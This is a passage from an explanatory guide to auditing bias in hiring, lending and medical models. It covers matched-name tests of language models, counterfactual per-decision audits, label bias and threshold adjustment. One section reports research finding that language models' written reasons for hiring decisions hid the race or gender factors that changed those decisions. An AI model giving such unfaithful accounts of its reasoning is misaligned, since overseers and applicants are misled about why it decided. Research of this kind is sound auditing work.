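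The auditor then runs every version with the same instructions and compares the results. Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models, which rated women moderately higher than men and generally did the same for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants compared with White ones. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes extending the test to eleven models, where the differences were often just a few percentage points. These models are now old, so the design of the test matters more than the results.

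Women also got the top rating more often than men among the district's actual applicants, but only the matched versions rule out the possibility that the women were better qualified.

### Counting reversed decisions

When the system answers yes or no, the auditor counts the pairs in which the two versions get different answers. Let $N$ be the number of pairs, $b$ the number in which only the White version succeeds and $c$ the number in which only the Black version does. Then

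$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad \text{reversal rate} = \frac{b+c}{N}$$

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used 24,024 pairs per model, built around real job postings. Two of its fourteen models show how far apart the two measures can be. (The split for Llama follows from its total of 3,643 reversals and its gap.)

| | GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the White version accepted | 953 | about 1,460 |
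| Only the Black version accepted | 443 | about 2,183 |
| Reversal rate | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| Gap | 2.12 points in favour of White names | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |

Llama gave different answers within roughly one pair in seven, which its gap of 3 points does not show. If the reversals had split evenly, the gap would have been zero and an audit of averages would have found nothing.

To find out whether a gap could be chance, auditors usually use McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs that got the same answer twice:

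$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the value is $509^2/1{,}396$, or about 186.

### Auditing one decision at a time

Reversals can also direct a reviewer to particular applicants. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) sets out an algorithm for scoring models. It divides the inputs into those that reflect merit and those that indicate a protected group. For each applicant $x$, it makes an altered file $x'$ in which the group inputs take the values of the more favoured group, and scores both. The shift is

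$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x')$$

where $s$ is the model's score. A negative shift means that the group inputs lowered the applicant's score. The algorithm flags the decision if one score clears the acceptance threshold and the other doesn't.

Suppose the threshold is 60 and three applicants from a less favoured group get these scores:

| Applicant | Original score | Altered score | Shift | Decision |
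|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 62 | −5 | Changes from reject to accept |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | −15 | Reject both times |
| 3 | 75 | 83 | −8 | Accept both times |

The model lowered all three applicants' scores, by 9.3 points on average, but only applicant 1, who had the smallest shift, lost the job because of it. An earlier version of Barach's method ranked decisions by how much of the score came from group inputs. It did worse than chance at finding reversals because it ignored how close each applicant was to the threshold. The other two shifts still matter, because applicant 3 would be at a disadvantage if the employer later ranked everyone it had accepted.

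Barach tested the algorithm on a model trained to predict high incomes from census records, as a stand-in for a hiring system. One rejected applicant scored 28.1. With the signs of sex, race and age neutralised, the score rose to 66.3, enough to advance. The algorithm also estimates how much each group input lowered the score, which was 9.83 points for sex, 7.16 for age and 4.52 for race. These estimates total 21.5 points, well short of the 38.1-point shift. They come from a simplified linear version of the model, while the shift comes from the model itself, so an auditor should rely on the shift and treat the estimates as a rough guide.

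Of all decisions, 8% changed, and in 0.9% the model had rejected someone who would otherwise have advanced. Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of these people, compared with 6% if reviewers chose cases by group membership. This advantage is less useful than it looks, because the algorithm has already found every reversal by that point and reviewers could start with those.

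Unlike Barach's scoring models, a language model can give different answers for the same file on different runs. If a model accepts a borderline applicant half the time under any name, a single run of each version will produce different decisions half the time, so one reversal is weak evidence that the name mattered. If the auditor runs each version ten times and the model accepts one version nine times and the other three times, chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. With thousands of files, the auditor would also have to correct for multiple tests.

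*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the apparent effect of names is instability of this kind. Four language models wrote nearly a million short summaries of synthetic résumés in which only the name was changed. Each summary had three factual sentences and one assessing the applicant's fit for the job. The researchers ran every version twice and measured the wording of the assessment. When changing the name produced an unusually large change in wording, rerunning the résumé with the same name also did so 72% to 88% of the time.

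They then had two models score applicants from 1 to 10 using only the assessment sentence. Average scores hardly differed between groups, but one applicant's scores under eight names differed by at least two points in 14% of cases with one model and 21% with the other. When the same models scored the résumé directly, the figures were 5% and 8%. An applicant who loses out this way can fairly complain of arbitrary treatment, even if nobody could prove discrimination. Rerunning files is also an easy way to find cases that need human review, and it requires no group data.

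### Why audits of language models disagree

Several recent audits have found small advantages for women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, but ten of the twelve other models tested on gender favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. Arcuschin and colleagues found hidden preferences for women in hiring in five of seven models, mostly of three to five points. Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men, which seems to conflict with these results, but they tested mostly older models and asked about pay instead of hiring. A model could plausibly invite more women to interview and still suggest paying them less, so an employer that uses a model for both tasks needs to test each one.

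The rest of the prompt can also affect the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks first used simple hiring prompts that included instructions not to discriminate, and found gaps close to zero. When they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, went from 2 points to 11 points in favour of Black applicants.

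Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in the decisions of GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when researchers gave the models information about Meta and asked for a yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning first, but returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page did not remove the gaps. A stricter standard may matter because it puts more applicants near the borderline, where a slight preference can change the decision.

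Telling a model which parts of a résumé to consider can also change the result. Keita and colleagues gave each model the full résumé but sometimes told it to estimate the salary from the name only. With that instruction, the Mistral model in their study, acting as an ordinary recruiter, estimated salaries $4,846 higher for the male versions, compared with $2,088 higher when it was told to use the whole profile. The gap widened in eight of ten combinations of model and recruiter role. No sensible employer would write such an instruction, so the larger figures show how much an instruction can increase the gap, not how large the gap would be in ordinary use.

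The most careful recent test that changed only the names found almost no difference between groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used twelve profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, under forty names, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the gap between Black and White names in yes-or-no decisions was −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.2).

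A null result means little unless the test could have detected a real gap, so the researchers planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.5 positions as 0.48, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The yes-or-no hiring result is precise enough to rule out gaps similar to those Karvonen and Marks reported, at least for these models and prompts. But the prompts were minimal and contained no company information, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias under that condition. Neither result shows how a current model behaves inside a particular employer's software. The only reliable way to find out is to run the test with that employer's prompt, job descriptions and acceptance threshold.

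Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the layout of the test can matter as much as the names. Models ranked the first candidate on a list 0.11 positions higher on average, about twice the largest effect of group membership, though the margin of error is too wide to be sure which effect was larger. When four identical applications appeared side by side under different names, the models always ranked them equal, as they did when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of the side-by-side sets with different names as tests of fairness or bias, but described none of the applications they had seen singly that way. An auditor should therefore submit the versions separately, or mix them with applications of varying quality.

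Audits can also disagree because they change different signals. For 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptive words. With the descriptions held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised DeepSeek's estimate by $1,208 when it acted as an ordinary recruiter. They had no significant effect on GPT-4o-mini's estimates in either role, but words typical of male profiles raised those estimates by 1% to 1.5%. Changing only the names would have missed this gap, while changing everything together would have found it without showing whether the model was responding to gender or to words that might reasonably matter for the job.

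### Whether the model's reasons reveal the bias

Researchers have doubted for some time that reading a model's explanation can replace running thousands of altered files, though reading would be much easier. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues among the earlier work on written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer.

Karvonen and Marks checked whether models' written reasons for hiring decisions mentioned race or gender. Where models showed a significant gap between groups, neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which produces longer reasoning before it answers, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the race or gender signals reversed its decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning did not acknowledge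 race or gender as a factor in any of those cases.

Keita and colleagues measured both the salary estimate and the written recommendation for the same files. Altering the name, title and pronouns significantly changed the salary estimate in four of eight combinations of model and role, but changed the share of adjectives expressing warmth or assertiveness in only one of sixteen comparisons. Someone who checked the recommendations for gender bias would have had little reason to suspect the salary estimates.

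Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated search for factors that affect decisions but don't appear in the reasons given for them. One language model reads 30 files and proposes factors that might matter. For each factor, a model writes two versions of each of many more files, one with the factor stronger and one with it weaker or absent. The system under test decides on both versions. Where the decisions differ, another model checks whether the reasons cite the factor. The search reports a factor if its effect is statistically significant and the reasons cite it in no more than 30% of those cases.

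This search found several preferences that an auditor with a list of protected groups would probably not have tested. Alibaba's QwQ-32B model favoured Spanish-speaking applicants by 4 points for a software job that had no language requirement. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone by 3 to 4 points. To check the search, the researchers instructed a model to favour or penalise certain factors, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret preferences and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

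Some models do mention group membership. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a mention does not show that the factor influenced the decision. Grok's answers on university admissions sometimes counted an applicant's background as a reason to admit, while its answers on loans described the same kind of information as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Testing whether that information affected the loan decisions requires comparing decisions on altered versions of the same file.

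Auditors can still use written reasons to help choose which factors to test, and contradictions between two explanations of the same facts may be revealing.

### What the test misses

A matched-input test covers only the signals the auditor thought to change. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the real teaching applications made little difference to the gaps in selection rates. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender fairly accurately from what remained. Karvonen and Marks produced racial gaps by adding one line about membership of a college's alumni network, using two historically Black colleges and two mostly White ones. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that dialect alone can affect a model's decisions. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues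 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it tests only the factors a language model proposes.

A bigger weakness of the method is that it misses rules that treat everyone alike but affect groups differently. The Dutch student-grant agency's risk scores did not depend on a student's name or country of origin, so changing these would not have changed any score. Anyone who relied on a matched-input test would have cleared the rules, even though they labeled students in some groups high-risk much more often than students in others.

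The same can happen with language models. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) ran about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs through nine language models, after removing names and other personal details. Swapping names therefore could not have changed the results. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group still ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, depending on the model. This doesn't prove that the models were biased, since the applicants may have differed in relevant ways. The researchers also work for Eightfold, a hiring software company, and were comparing the language models with its product, which scored 0.957.

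In Barach's experiment, women's selection rate under the income model was only 0.078 of men's. Reversing every decision that the algorithm flagged raised the ratio to 0.449, still far below the four-fifths threshold, because education and working hours also differ between men and women. Whether an employer can justify such a gap depends on whether those inputs predict good work, which altering group signals can't show. A failed test also doesn't identify the source of a bias, since a language model can react to names even if the labels are fair.

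Finally, a tool can pass because it cannot judge applicants well. A program that gave every applicant the same score would show no gap and no reversals. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025), an audit of eight AI platforms used to screen résumés, found this problem in practice. Besides comparing matched résumés, Webster submitted résumés that did not fit the job and others with manipulated keywords. Several models that had looked relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

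An auditor can guard against this by adding a few clearly unsuitable applicants to the test and checking that the tool rejects them, but this catches only the worst tools. Checking how well a tool judges ordinary applicants still requires reliable evidence of who was qualified.

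## Finding out whether the data are biased

An auditor who finds a gap between two groups, or finds none, still doesn't know whether the labels used to train the model were right. If the labels are right but the model has learned them badly, better inputs or more training may help. If the labels are wrong, more training on them teaches the model the same mistakes, so the organisation needs better labels or some way to limit what the model learns from the bad ones.

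### Why retraining on the same labels changes nothing

In the worked example, past managers marked 100 of group B's 500 qualified applicants as unsuitable, and the model copied the managers' judgements exactly. The equal opportunity gap depends on whether the auditor uses the managers' judgements or the applicants' actual qualifications to decide who counts as qualified.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
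|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of those the managers marked suitable | 500 of 500 (100%) | 400 of 400 (100%) | 0 |
| Accepted, of those in fact qualified | 500 of 500 (100%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 20 points |

The employer's files contain only what the auditor needs for the top row, and by that measure the model is perfect.

Training adjusts a model to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and the labels. Here the mismatch is already zero, so there is nothing left to adjust. Using a larger model, or ten times as many decisions from the same managers, would give the same result. Testing the new model on files held back from training wouldn't reveal the bias either, because the same managers labelled those files. Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias will probably go unnoticed whenever the training and test data share it. A model that matched the managers' decisions less closely might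 be fairer, but its developer would see only a drop in accuracy.

Some label errors don't cause this kind of harm. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) distinguishes label bias from label noise, which is any disagreement between the recorded label and the intended one. If the managers had misjudged both groups equally often and at random, their errors would have made the training data worse without teaching the model to favor group A.

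### How much damage wrong labels do

Researchers can measure the damage only if they know which labels are wrong, so they usually treat a dataset as correct and corrupt part of it on purpose. Ceccon and colleagues did this in the study that also tested leaving a group out of the training data. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data and left the test data alone. In the income dataset, for example, they relabelled some women who earned more than $50,000 as earning less.

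The table shows the equal opportunity gap under each condition. Proxy strength is how well a second model predicts group membership, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

| Dataset and trait | Original gap | Group left out of training | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
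| Income, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Local crime rates, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Income, gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Credit risk, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Reoffending, ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

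Flipping 20% of the positive labels widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in four of the eight comparisons. For gender in the income data, it widened the gap as much as removing every woman from the training data did.

Flipping labels widened the gap most where the inputs included strong proxies for group membership. In the two datasets with the weakest proxies, even flipping every positive label did not significantly change the gap. The researchers also removed the inputs most closely related to group membership, one at a time, from two of the datasets. With each removal, the flipped labels widened the gap less.

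A variation on the worked example shows why. Suppose the managers had picked their 100 wrongly rejected applicants at random from group B's qualified people. If the inputs reveal group membership, a model will learn that qualified applicants are labeled "suitable" 100% of the time in group A and 80% in group B. An employer who ranks applicants by score to fill 900 places will then take all 500 qualified applicants from A and only 400 from B. If the inputs reveal nothing about the group, the same labels will lead the model to give every qualified applicant a score of 90%, and the places will split about evenly, 450 to each group.

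Wrong labels still do harm when proxies are weak. In the employment data, the true positive rate of the advantaged group fell as well, because the model could not confine the error to one group. The gap between groups then stays small, but the model rejects more of the qualified people in every group.

These results also suggest that a popular remedy, collecting more data on the disadvantaged group, won't help much if nobody has checked the labels. When 20% of the group's positive labels were wrong, leaving the group out of training gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons than including it did. Most of these differences were well within the margin of error, so they are little reason to exclude anyone. Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data to test models before using it to train them.

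### How label bias passes into a model's scores

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) derives a formula for how much of the bias in the labels ends up in the model and tests it on real university applications.

They started with 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 admissions cycle. Each had a résumé, transcripts, essays and three letters of recommendation, and admissions officers had scored it from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct and then added a bias in favour of men. If $Y$ is the officers' score, the biased label is

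$$Y' = \begin{cases} Y + Z & \text{for men} \\ Y - Z & \text{for women} \end{cases}$$

where $Z$ is a random amount with average $b$. Men therefore gain $b$ points on average and women lose $b$. The researchers varied $b$ from 0 to 2.5. The top of that range is extreme, since it opens a gap of five points when most applicants score between 10 and 17.

The researchers used embeddings of the documents as inputs. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text, and no single number has a plain meaning. They left out the applicants' recorded gender and trained a simple linear model to predict the biased scores from about 1,000 inputs.

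A matched-input test measured the result as the average difference between the model's scores for a male and a female version of each application.

The formula follows from what a well-trained model does, which is to predict the average label for files like the one in front of it. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability, judging from the inputs alone, that file $x$ belongs to a man. The average amount that the bias adds to the label of such a file is

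$$b\,\pi(x) - b\,(1-\pi(x)) = 2b\,\pi(x) - b$$

Replacing the female version $x_f$ with the male version $x_m$ raises $\pi$, and so raises the score by $2b\,[\pi(x_m)-\pi(x_f)]$. Averaged over all applications, this comes on top of any difference that a model trained on the original scores would already show:

$$\text{bias with biased labels} = \text{bias with original labels} + 2b \cdot \mathbb{E}[\pi(x_m) - \pi(x_f)]$$

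The last factor measures how clearly the inputs reveal gender. It ranges from 0, when they reveal nothing and the matched-input test detects none of the label bias, to 1, when they reveal gender completely and the whole gap of $2b$ passes into the scores. In this study it was 0.91, so with $b=1$ women would score an extra 1.82 points lower than men, even though the model was given no gender field.

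The measured bias followed the formula closely. When the researchers switched to other embeddings that revealed gender less clearly (0.67), the bias grew more slowly, as the formula implies. They also imagined a programme that admits the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores. As $b$ rose to 2.5, the share of women admitted fell to almost zero. The average original score of those admitted also fell, because less qualified men took the places of more qualified women.

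The formula assumes that the bias in the labels depends only on group membership. Real prejudice may be more selective. For instance, managers may mark down mothers but not other women, in which case the formula would no longer be exact. The general point should still hold, because a model can reproduce a prejudice against mothers only if its inputs help to identify them.

### Failing a matched-input test with fair labels

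The formula also has a term for the bias that remains when $b$ is zero, and this term may not be zero. Isley and colleagues found that a model trained on the officers' original scores rated the male versions 0.64 points lower than the female ones, give or take 0.56. The margin is wide, so the true effect could be small, but a model can apparently fail a matched-input test even if its labels are fair.

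For a linear model, the size of the failure is

$$\text{bias} = \sum_j s_j\,\alpha_j$$

where $s_j$ is the average change in input $j$ when the auditor turns the female version of a file into the male one, and $\alpha_j$ is the weight the model gives that input. Bias appears whenever inputs that shift with gender also carry weight in the prediction, unless the effects happen to cancel.

Fair labels can produce such weights if the inputs leave out something relevant. Suppose public service deserves extra points, women have done more of it, and the embeddings capture it poorly. The model can then improve its predictions by giving points for signs that the applicant is a woman. A man who has done just as much public service gets less credit than he should, even though nobody who scored the applications was prejudiced against men. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias.

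The evidence supports this explanation. After the researchers accounted for several hundred detailed facts about each application, the officers' scores showed no significant difference between men and women. Models given those facts showed almost no bias in the matched-input test.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the usual account of Amazon's failed recruiting tool. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The company trained them on résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men. The system penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon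 edited the programs to ignore particular terms, but this did not guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. By early 2017 it had disbanded the team. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

Isley and colleagues point out that omitted variable bias could have produced this penalty, which people usually attribute to the model learning from prejudiced hiring. If the system's inputs left out facts that mattered for the job and were related to gender, a word such as "women's" could have acquired a negative weight without any prejudice in the labels.

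Nobody outside Amazon can tell which explanation is right, and both may be. Dastin reports that the system often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results that seemed almost random. This fits the idea of poor inputs, since the system evidently lacked much of the information a recruiter needs. Deleting the word "women's" fixes neither problem, because prejudiced labels have to be replaced and missing information has to be added.

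### Changing what the model can see

Where better labels aren't available, the formula implies that the inputs should reveal less about gender. The obvious way to do this is redaction, which removes names, pronouns and other signs of gender before the embeddings are computed. Isley and colleagues trained a model to guess each applicant's gender after redaction. Its score fell from 99.6% to 81.3%, where 50% is chance, so bias in the labels could still reach the predictions through the remaining clues. A redacted system passes the matched-input test regardless, because redaction makes the male and female versions of a file identical.

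Another method averages the scores of both versions of every application, so it also passes the test automatically. But it admitted substantially fewer women than the best method in the study. The model trained on fair labels had given higher scores for signs of being a woman, which stood in for real merits that the embeddings missed. Averaging removed that advantage without accounting for those merits in another way.

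A third approach adjusts the embeddings until they no longer correlate with gender. This pushes each group's share of the places towards its share of the applicants, which penalises whichever group is better qualified. In the United States, it may also be unlawful balancing by sex or race.

Isley and colleagues had more success by choosing which information to give the scoring model. Working with the admissions staff, they wrote a rubric of 396 measures that the officers consider relevant. Most come from transcripts, such as grades in particular courses. The rest cover work history, the quality of the essays and the strength of the recommendations. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the values from each application, and the scoring model used these instead of the embeddings.

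Gender was hard to guess from the rubric, with a score of 61.7%. At every level of injected bias, the rubric model showed almost no bias in the matched-input test and admitted the class that was most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores. The results were similar when the researchers injected a bias by race, although they ran no matched-input test for race. They also measured merit by first-year grades in core quantitative courses, which are harder to corrupt. By this measure, the rubric model again chose better students than the embedding model, though the comparison could include only people who had been admitted and enrolled.

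*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) explains how a model with less information can do better, using the example of predicting crime from arrest records. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably offended less, because fewer offences lead to the same arrest record there. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future. But heavy policing makes another arrest more likely, so a model trained to predict arrests will use neighbourhood to raise the risk score of the person less likely to offend.

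The general rule concerns an input $Z$, given the other inputs $X$. If predictions depend on $Z$ in a straight line, leaving it out gives predictions of the true outcome $Y$ that are at least as good whenever

$$\text{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)$$

have opposite signs, where $Y'$ is the recorded label. In words, $Z$ should go if it points one way for the label and the other way for the truth. If the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, this can't happen, and more inputs are as useful as people generally assume.

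A developer can calculate the sign of the correlation with the recorded label but usually has to guess the sign of the correlation with the true outcome. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the rule to 25,918 real felony arrests, they had to simulate the offending, and whether it was better to drop the neighbourhood depended on their assumptions. A rubric is a practical way round this, because experts can often say which facts are relevant even if they can't estimate a correlation.

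Accuracy on the recorded labels doesn't help developers choose between the models. In the admissions study, models that used embeddings, with or without the rubric, predicted the biased scores better than the rubric alone did but predicted the original scores worse, so a developer who followed the normal practice of picking the most accurate model would have picked the wrong one.

The rubric succeeded partly because the researchers built it from the guide that officers use to score applications, and then judged the models by those officers' scores. An employer whose managers can't explain what they look for, or look for the wrong things, would get less from this approach. The method also takes a lot of expert time, and the evidence comes from a single programme.

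In a further experiment, the researchers biased the labels in favour of economics, business and engineering majors, most of whom were men. The rubric model still passed the matched-input test and admitted more women than the embedding model. But the rubric includes an applicant's major, so the model learned to overvalue those subjects. As the bias increased, it eventually admitted a weaker class than the embedding model did. Restricting the inputs can keep a model from learning to penalise women as such, but wrong labels can still distort the weight it gives to legitimate qualifications.

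### Replacing the label

The best evidence that changing the label can work comes from the health-care program that predicted costs instead of needs. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access to data. They had the program's inputs, its predictions and separate health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for extra care, and doctors considered others for it if their scores were above the 55th percentile.

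The program did not use race as an input, and it was fair when judged against cost, the label it was trained to predict. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of risk scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The researchers then asked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other clinical measurements also indicated that Black patients were sicker. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups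 were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

To isolate the effect of the label, they trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the label. None of the inputs included race. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores from each model.

| Label the model predicts | Black patients in the group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
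|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients accounted for less of the hospital's spending, but that matters only if the aim is to find expensive patients. A developer might have thought any of the three labels reasonable.

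Human review made far less difference. Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Among patients with similar risk scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed only the label, using one that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

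Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label biases "are fixable", and in this case they were. The hospital already had a better label in its medical records, but many organisations don't have one. The new label, which counts diagnoses, probably still understates the needs of people with poor access to care, because they see doctors less often and so have fewer chances to be diagnosed. It presumably understates them by less than counting costs does.

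When cost is the only label available, changing the inputs can recover part of the benefit of a better label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the same data to train two models to predict future costs. One used all 150 inputs, while the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. Choosing patients with the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more people who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, however many places the programme had.

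### Practical checks

An organisation can begin by writing down what its model should predict and what it actually predicts. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, recommend this because they found that models that predicted the wrong thing were far more common than models that predicted the right thing but did so inaccurately for some group. The mismatch is easy to overlook. In their guide, an imaginary auditor asks what a hospital's "risk engine" predicts, and the team that uses it can only answer "risk". The auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts costs. Models used by lenders and courts also predict substitutes, because no column in their data records creditworthiness or criminality.

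If several labels are plausible, the developer can train a model on each and compare whom they select, as in the table above. The choice of label may not matter much if it barely changes the result, but somebody should have to justify it if it doubles one group's share of the people selected.

Some automatic checks for wrong labels need no outside evidence. Ceccon and colleagues propose comparing how well a model separates positive from negative cases in each group, since mislabelled cases make the two harder to separate. In their experiments, this measure rose as they flipped more labels, although it barely changed in the reoffending data. It has no agreed threshold, and it can't distinguish bad labels from real differences between groups.

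The measure would also miss errors that follow a consistent pattern. In the worked example, the model reproduces the managers' judgements perfectly for both groups, so the measure would be zero. The health-care program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so it would probably have passed too.

In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) try to find individual bad labels. Their method estimates how much each training case pushes the model towards its mistakes on test cases. In a set of handwritten fours and nines, they relabelled a fifth of the nines as fours. The method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the right ones. The signal was weaker on chest X-rays. The method also needs reliable test labels, because it uses them to identify the model's mistakes.

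Measuring proxy strength is easier. A high score means that any bias in the labels is likely to fall mainly on the disadvantaged group, though it doesn't prove that the labels are biased. The score also indicates whether removing inputs is worth trying. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxy for marital status from the income data, the gap shrank a great deal. Doing the same for ethnicity in the employment data, where proxies were weak, hardly changed anything.

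The labels still need to be compared with an independent measure of the truth, such as laboratory results in a hospital or a work-sample test in hiring. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small part of the population if collecting it for everyone is too expensive. Even if that sample is too small to train a model, it can show which of several existing models does best.

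The most informative people to include are those the organisation rejected. In the worked example, the managers and the model rejected 500 applicants from group A, none of whom were qualified, and 600 from group B, including 100 who were qualified. Suppose the employer picks 60 rejected applicants at random from each group and gives them a reliable test. On average, 10 of the 60 from group B will pass and none from group A. If wrongful rejections were equally common in both groups, a split that uneven would occur by chance in only about one in 800 samples.

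The same sample lets the employer estimate the figure missing from its files. If 10 of 60 pass, about 100 of the 600 rejected applicants were qualified, which makes group B's true positive rate 400 out of 500, or 80%. With so few people tested, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 88%, but even its upper end is well below the 100% in the recorded data. The employer should also test some people it accepted, in case the managers were too lenient with one group.

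This works only as well as the new test. If the same managers review the files again, they may make the same mistakes. New assessors may share their prejudices, so they should at least judge the applicants without seeing the original decisions. Even a good test only predicts how someone would perform in the job. To observe that directly, the employer would have to hire some applicants it would normally reject.

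## Adjusting decisions without retraining

An organisation whose system fails an audit can often change who gets accepted without changing the model. It keeps the model's scores and changes only the rule that turns them into decisions, which suits an employer or lender that bought its model from a vendor and can't retrain it. Most methods require knowing each applicant's demographic group, and many also require a reliable record of who was qualified.

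### A separate threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues designed the best-known method to close the equal opportunity gap. A lender starts with past scores, outcomes and group membership. For every possible threshold, it works out what share of good borrowers and what share of defaulters it would accept in each group. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100 and four of the thresholds give these figures:

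| Threshold | A: good borrowers accepted | A: defaulters accepted | B: good borrowers accepted | B: defaulters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70% | 10% | 35% | 5% |
| 60 | 80% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| 50 | 85% | 35% | 80% | 30% |
| 40 | 90% | 50% | 90% | 60% |

With a threshold of 60 for everyone, the lender accepts 80% of group A's good borrowers but only 60% of group B's. Lowering B's threshold to 50 closes the gap. A threshold of 40 for both groups would also close it, so the lender chooses among such pairs of thresholds by weighing the cost of a default against the profit it loses by refusing a good borrower.

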